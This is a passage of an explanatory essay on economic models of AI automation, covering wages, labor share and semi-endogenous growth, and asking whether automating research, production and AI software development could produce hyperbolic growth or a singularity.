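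In Restrepo's model, no fixed resource limits growth, so wages don't collapse as they do in Hanson's. Restrepo assumes that energy expands along with compute and that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. Even if it kept falling, wages would not change as long as it fell at the same rate for all work, since each unit of compute would produce correspondingly more. Workers' wages would fall if AI improved faster at their own skill than at everything else.

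People may also prefer to buy some services from other people. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. They note that motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of the work of horses and sailboats, yet total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero. But if spending on human services stayed constant while output grew a hundredfold, workers' pay would at best stay constant, and their share of income would fall to a hundredth of its earlier level. They conclude that economic theory cannot predict the prices of such "old-fashioned services".

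Restrepo doubts that a preference for human workers can keep wages growing. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was always available. He thinks some work that isn't essential for growth, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, may remain entirely human, but only because wages there would be too low to make automation worthwhile.

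High wages would not necessarily give workers much power. In 2020, Trammell and Korinek imagined a strike that would work only if production required people, so they found a significant labor share reassuring. If capital and labor are gross complements, a general strike stops production entirely. In the economy with ρ = 0.5, where wages rose tenfold and the labor share fell from 60% to 6%, a general strike would reduce output by only 12%.

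## Automating research, alone and together with production

In the models of production, technology improves at a given pace and AI changes only who or what makes the goods. But AI may transform research first. An AI model's answer is information, which any number of people can use at once. Trammell and Korinek also cite a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which "scientists and researchers" ranked most exposed to language models among 11 occupational groups. The survey therefore includes economies in which machines do research while production still needs people.

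### Why growth needs more researchers

Trammell and Korinek mostly use the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Output is proportional to AL, where A is the general level of technology and L is the number of workers. A constant fraction of workers do research, and technology grows at the rate:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If λ is lower, growth less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to an eighth of what it was, unless research effort increases.

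Growth is steady when the two effects cancel out:

g_A = (λ/β) g_L

With a constant population, growth would slow towards zero. The equation can also be used to estimate λ/β, the research returns ratio, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio at about one third. At that ratio, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year sustains technology growth of a third of a percent a year. Actual growth has been faster because the fraction of people who do research has also risen.

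### Replacing researchers with machines

If machines can replace researchers, capital takes the place of labor in the research equation. Capital grows in line with output, which is proportional to AL, so:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ

Better technology now leads to more research. If λ is greater than β, technology grows faster the more advanced it is, and growth is hyperbolic even with a constant population. If λ is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of machines. Long-run growth still depends on population growth, but it rises from λ/β to λ/(β − λ) times the population growth rate.

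In 2024, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimated a higher ratio than Bloom and colleagues had. They argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as more people have become researchers, so a count of researchers overstates the growth of research effort. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about three fifths.

Chips and software have much higher ratios. The efficiency of chips has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the number of people working to improve them has grown only a fifth as fast. For software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed several areas of AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and found that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly.

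The table shows long-run technology growth if the number of people grows by 1% a year.

| Evidence | λ/β | With human researchers | With automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| Whole economy (Ekerdt and Wu) | 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| AI software | above 1 | above 1% | hyperbolic |
| Chips | about 5 | 5% | hyperbolic |

The ratios for chips and software are probably too high, because both fields also benefit from ideas and inputs from elsewhere. Rapid progress in one field also would not make the whole economy grow as quickly if other fields remained difficult to improve.

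The summary table in the 2025 revision classifies research feedback as weak, intermediate or strong, but its footnote misprints the ratio λ/β as λ/(λ − β). The misprinted expression is undefined in the intermediate case, where λ equals β.

Even below the threshold, growth could be fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency. There are about as many human researchers worldwide. The stock of computing power has doubled about every ten months, so if that trend has continued, the figure was around 20 million by December 2026. Investment also has room to grow, since information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP.

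At a ratio of one third, a hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about ten times as advanced as it would otherwise be, including the effect of the extra capital. If the research also led to machines that could do all production work, the acceleration would become permanent.

### Why AI could be better at research than people

The estimates for the whole economy describe human research, and research by AI could have higher returns. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange information slowly. An AI company can spend more money on a larger, well-integrated system, which might raise λ. Trammell and Korinek compare this to the benefits of cities and laboratories, arguing that we would underestimate what a larger population could achieve if we imagined everyone living on a separate farm.

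AI could also avoid the decline in ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe, because a company can run many copies of its best model. This is a reason to use their ratio of three fifths for automated research, even though the ratio has been lower for the human workforce.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model how AI might make ideas easier to find. They treat new ideas as combinations of old ones, so a researcher with access to 10 ideas has about a thousand possible combinations, and one with access to 100 has about 10^30. Trammell and Korinek explain in the 2020 version that a researcher's output currently seems to grow only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so ten times as many accessible ideas produce ten times as many discoveries. If AI could search the combinations well enough for output to grow with even the tenth root of their number, the same increase would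 produce about a thousand times as many discoveries, and growth would eventually become hyperbolic. AI already helps to find promising combinations of chemicals for new drugs, but the model's conclusion holds only if AI improves research generally in the same way and continues to do so as the number of ideas grows.

### What could hold automated research back

Some research has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the results of the previous one. Technology growth may therefore have a maximum rate, however many people or machines do the research. Automation would bring the economy to this maximum sooner, but growth would then stay constant. Bloom and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because λ/β can be one third whether both exponents are large or both are close to zero. The maximum might rise as better hardware reduces the need for sequential work, though Trammell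 and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much.

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell examines another explanation for why growth has stayed steady despite ever more researchers. As the population grows, companies develop more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues found that individual products also need growing research effort, but entrepreneurs may replace a product with a new one when it becomes too hard to improve. Trammell believes that most, but not all, of the decline in progress per researcher is because ideas are getting harder to find. He worries that people who study advanced AI, himself included, have relied too much on the semi-endogenous model.

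He also found that almost all models of the alternative kind imply that society could make output infinite in an arbitrarily short time by concentrating research on fewer and fewer products. The exception, published by Alwyn Young in 1998, assumes that extra research on any one product soon becomes almost useless. Trammell finds this plausible, since perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If there is such a speed limit, growth after full automation would be at most double-exponential. He thinks it much less likely that the other models are right and companies have wasted enormous amounts of research on trivial product variety. In that case, automated researchers could greatly accelerate growth just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago.

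Research may also need information that only real economic activity can provide. Recent AI systems learned from internet data, and further progress may require data on what people learn in their jobs. Even with millions of brilliant virtual researchers, progress would then depend on the growth of output, so the high ratio for software might not be enough for an explosion.

The 2020 version has a simple model of such learning by doing, in which technology improves through production alone. The production function is Cobb-Douglas, and growth explodes once machines do more than a fraction β/(β + λ) of production tasks. If experience had the same returns as Bloom and colleagues estimate for research, this threshold would be three quarters.

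Finally, faster research could remove the reward for innovating. A company profits from a better production method only until a competitor finds an even better one. If innovations came ever faster, the time to profit from each would shrink towards zero, and investors would stop funding research. Many models of this process already treat capital as the only input to research, yet they do not predict explosive growth, because profits limit how much research companies do. In one model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, AI speeds up one of two stages of innovation, which shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other, so growth slows. This obstacle is the easiest to change through policy, since governments can fund or subsidize research that companies find unprofitable.

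### Automating production as well

The threshold is lower if capital can also do more of the work in production. Suppose that research is fully automated and that output comes from a Cobb-Douglas function in which capital receives a share α of income:

Y ∝ A K^α

g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^λ

With a constant population and capital that grows in line with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation gives:

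g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if λ/(1 − α) exceeds β, or equivalently if the capital share α exceeds 1 − λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, for example, the capital share must exceed two thirds. At exactly two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to 3% more capital and therefore 3% more research, which just compensates for ideas becoming 3% harder to find. With a higher capital share, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

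At Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of three fifths, the threshold is 40%. Capital's share in US private business was already 42% in 2023, so in this model full automation of research could start hyperbolic growth without any further automation of production. But the Cobb-Douglas function overstates how well machines replace workers today. If capital and labor are gross complements, a shortage of workers limits output, and hyperbolic growth requires λ to exceed β.

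If machines do all production work, α is effectively one, and growth is hyperbolic as long as capital contributes anything to research. Earlier, full automation of production led only to double-exponential growth because technology improved at a fixed rate, whereas here the growing stock of machines also speeds up research.

If a fixed resource such as land receives 5% of income, capital's share can be at most 95%. Hyperbolic growth then requires λ/β to exceed 0.05, and the estimate of one third is far above that. Even if machines did only a fifth of research, meaning that capital's exponent were λ/5, the ratio would be about 0.07 and growth would still be hyperbolic.

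This conclusion changes if resources are gross complements to everything else, because their share of income then rises as machines multiply. At a research returns ratio of one third, growth would stop accelerating once that share reached about a third. Growth would eventually slow even with production and research both fully automated, but only after a long period of acceleration.

The same feedback may have operated before. In 1993, Michael Kremer used a similar model, with people in place of machines, to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. More people had more ideas, better technology produced more food, and more food supported more people. The feedback weakened when population stopped growing in line with output, but machines could restore it.

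### Feedback within AI research

AI companies might start a faster version of this process without waiting for new factories. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve the software again. In the research equation, L becomes computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so progress accelerates if λ exceeds β for software alone. Eth and Davidson think this is likely, and that AI could then advance dramatically within months. The main obstacles they see are the fixed number of chips, which limits how many experiments AI researchers can run, and the months it can take to train a new system. They expect workarounds, because better algorithms have already made experiments and training more efficient.

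*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. In the model, higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

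A little automation outside software can matter, as a simplified example shows. Suppose software has a ratio of 0.9 and AI does all the research, so software alone falls just short of the threshold of one for explosive growth. Chips have a ratio of 5, and AI does 5% of chip research, meaning that a 1% increase in AI's research capacity raises total chip research effort by 0.05%. Since better chips also increase AI's research capacity, the two contributions add up to 0.9 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.15, which is above the threshold.

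Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity within six years if other sectors are 5% automated and software research is fully automated at the start, which is a strong assumption. The result still holds when bottlenecks are added, as long as the remaining human tasks are automated fast enough, which is also a strong assumption.

The September 2026 scenarios seem to contradict this, although Korinek co-wrote both papers. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives the same fraction of GDP with or without AI. A 32% higher GDP therefore means 32% more research effort, which would raise a 1% growth rate of ideas to no more than about 1.3%. At a research returns ratio of 0.35, the stock of ideas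 would take decades to become about 10% larger than without AI, where it would level off.

The scenarios also have no feedback from new ideas to AI itself. Korinek and colleagues choose the pace of AI progress directly, so that choice already includes any effect of AI improving itself. They describe their estimate of the effect on innovation as "likely a lower bound". The estimate shows how little a larger research budget achieves by 2030, but it is not evidence about whether AI research can accelerate itself.

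### Explosive growth without a singularity

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that equations like these make a singularity look easier to reach than it is. When the yearly increase in A depends on a power of A, any growth faster than exponential takes A to infinity in finite time. But if the yearly increase is proportional to A log A, growth is double-exponential and never reaches a singularity. This could happen if AI researchers learned a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that few equations fall into this intermediate range, and that slightly stronger diminishing returns would end the acceleration.

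Ord's more important argument concerns generation time, the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop, for example by using one AI system to build the next. If every generation takes three months, capabilities cannot become infinite by any date, even if each improvement is much larger than the last. But if each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and even equal improvements add up to infinity. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero. Ord expects the acceleration to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. Eth and Davidson expect training to become faster, which would postpone that point but could not remove it.

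Ord also objects that A in the model by Davidson and colleagues measures efficiency, the amount of AI labor that a given amount of computing power provides. Raising A therefore amounts to adding researchers of the same ability rather than making them more intelligent. This makes the model something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on increasing its own intelligence. Ord's objections weaken the case for a singularity much more than the case for a period of very fast progress.

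### Early signs of automated research

AI already does parts of AI research. Ord's examples include finding better algorithms for training neural networks, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. In 2025, Trammell and Korinek cited an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that the maximum length of tasks AI can handle had been doubling about every seven months. They also cited a 2024 study in which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that capital's share in AI research was growing at an accelerating pace.

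Trammell and Korinek also note that in 2025 people needed far less data than AI to learn comparable skills. If the gap is a factor of about 10,000 and the data that AI needs halves each year, as Eth and Davidson's review suggests, AI would catch up in about 13 years. It could catch up sooner if it speeds up its own development. Trammell and Korinek add that economic data might give little warning of such an acceleration, because a feedback loop within research could run for some time before it noticeably affected output.
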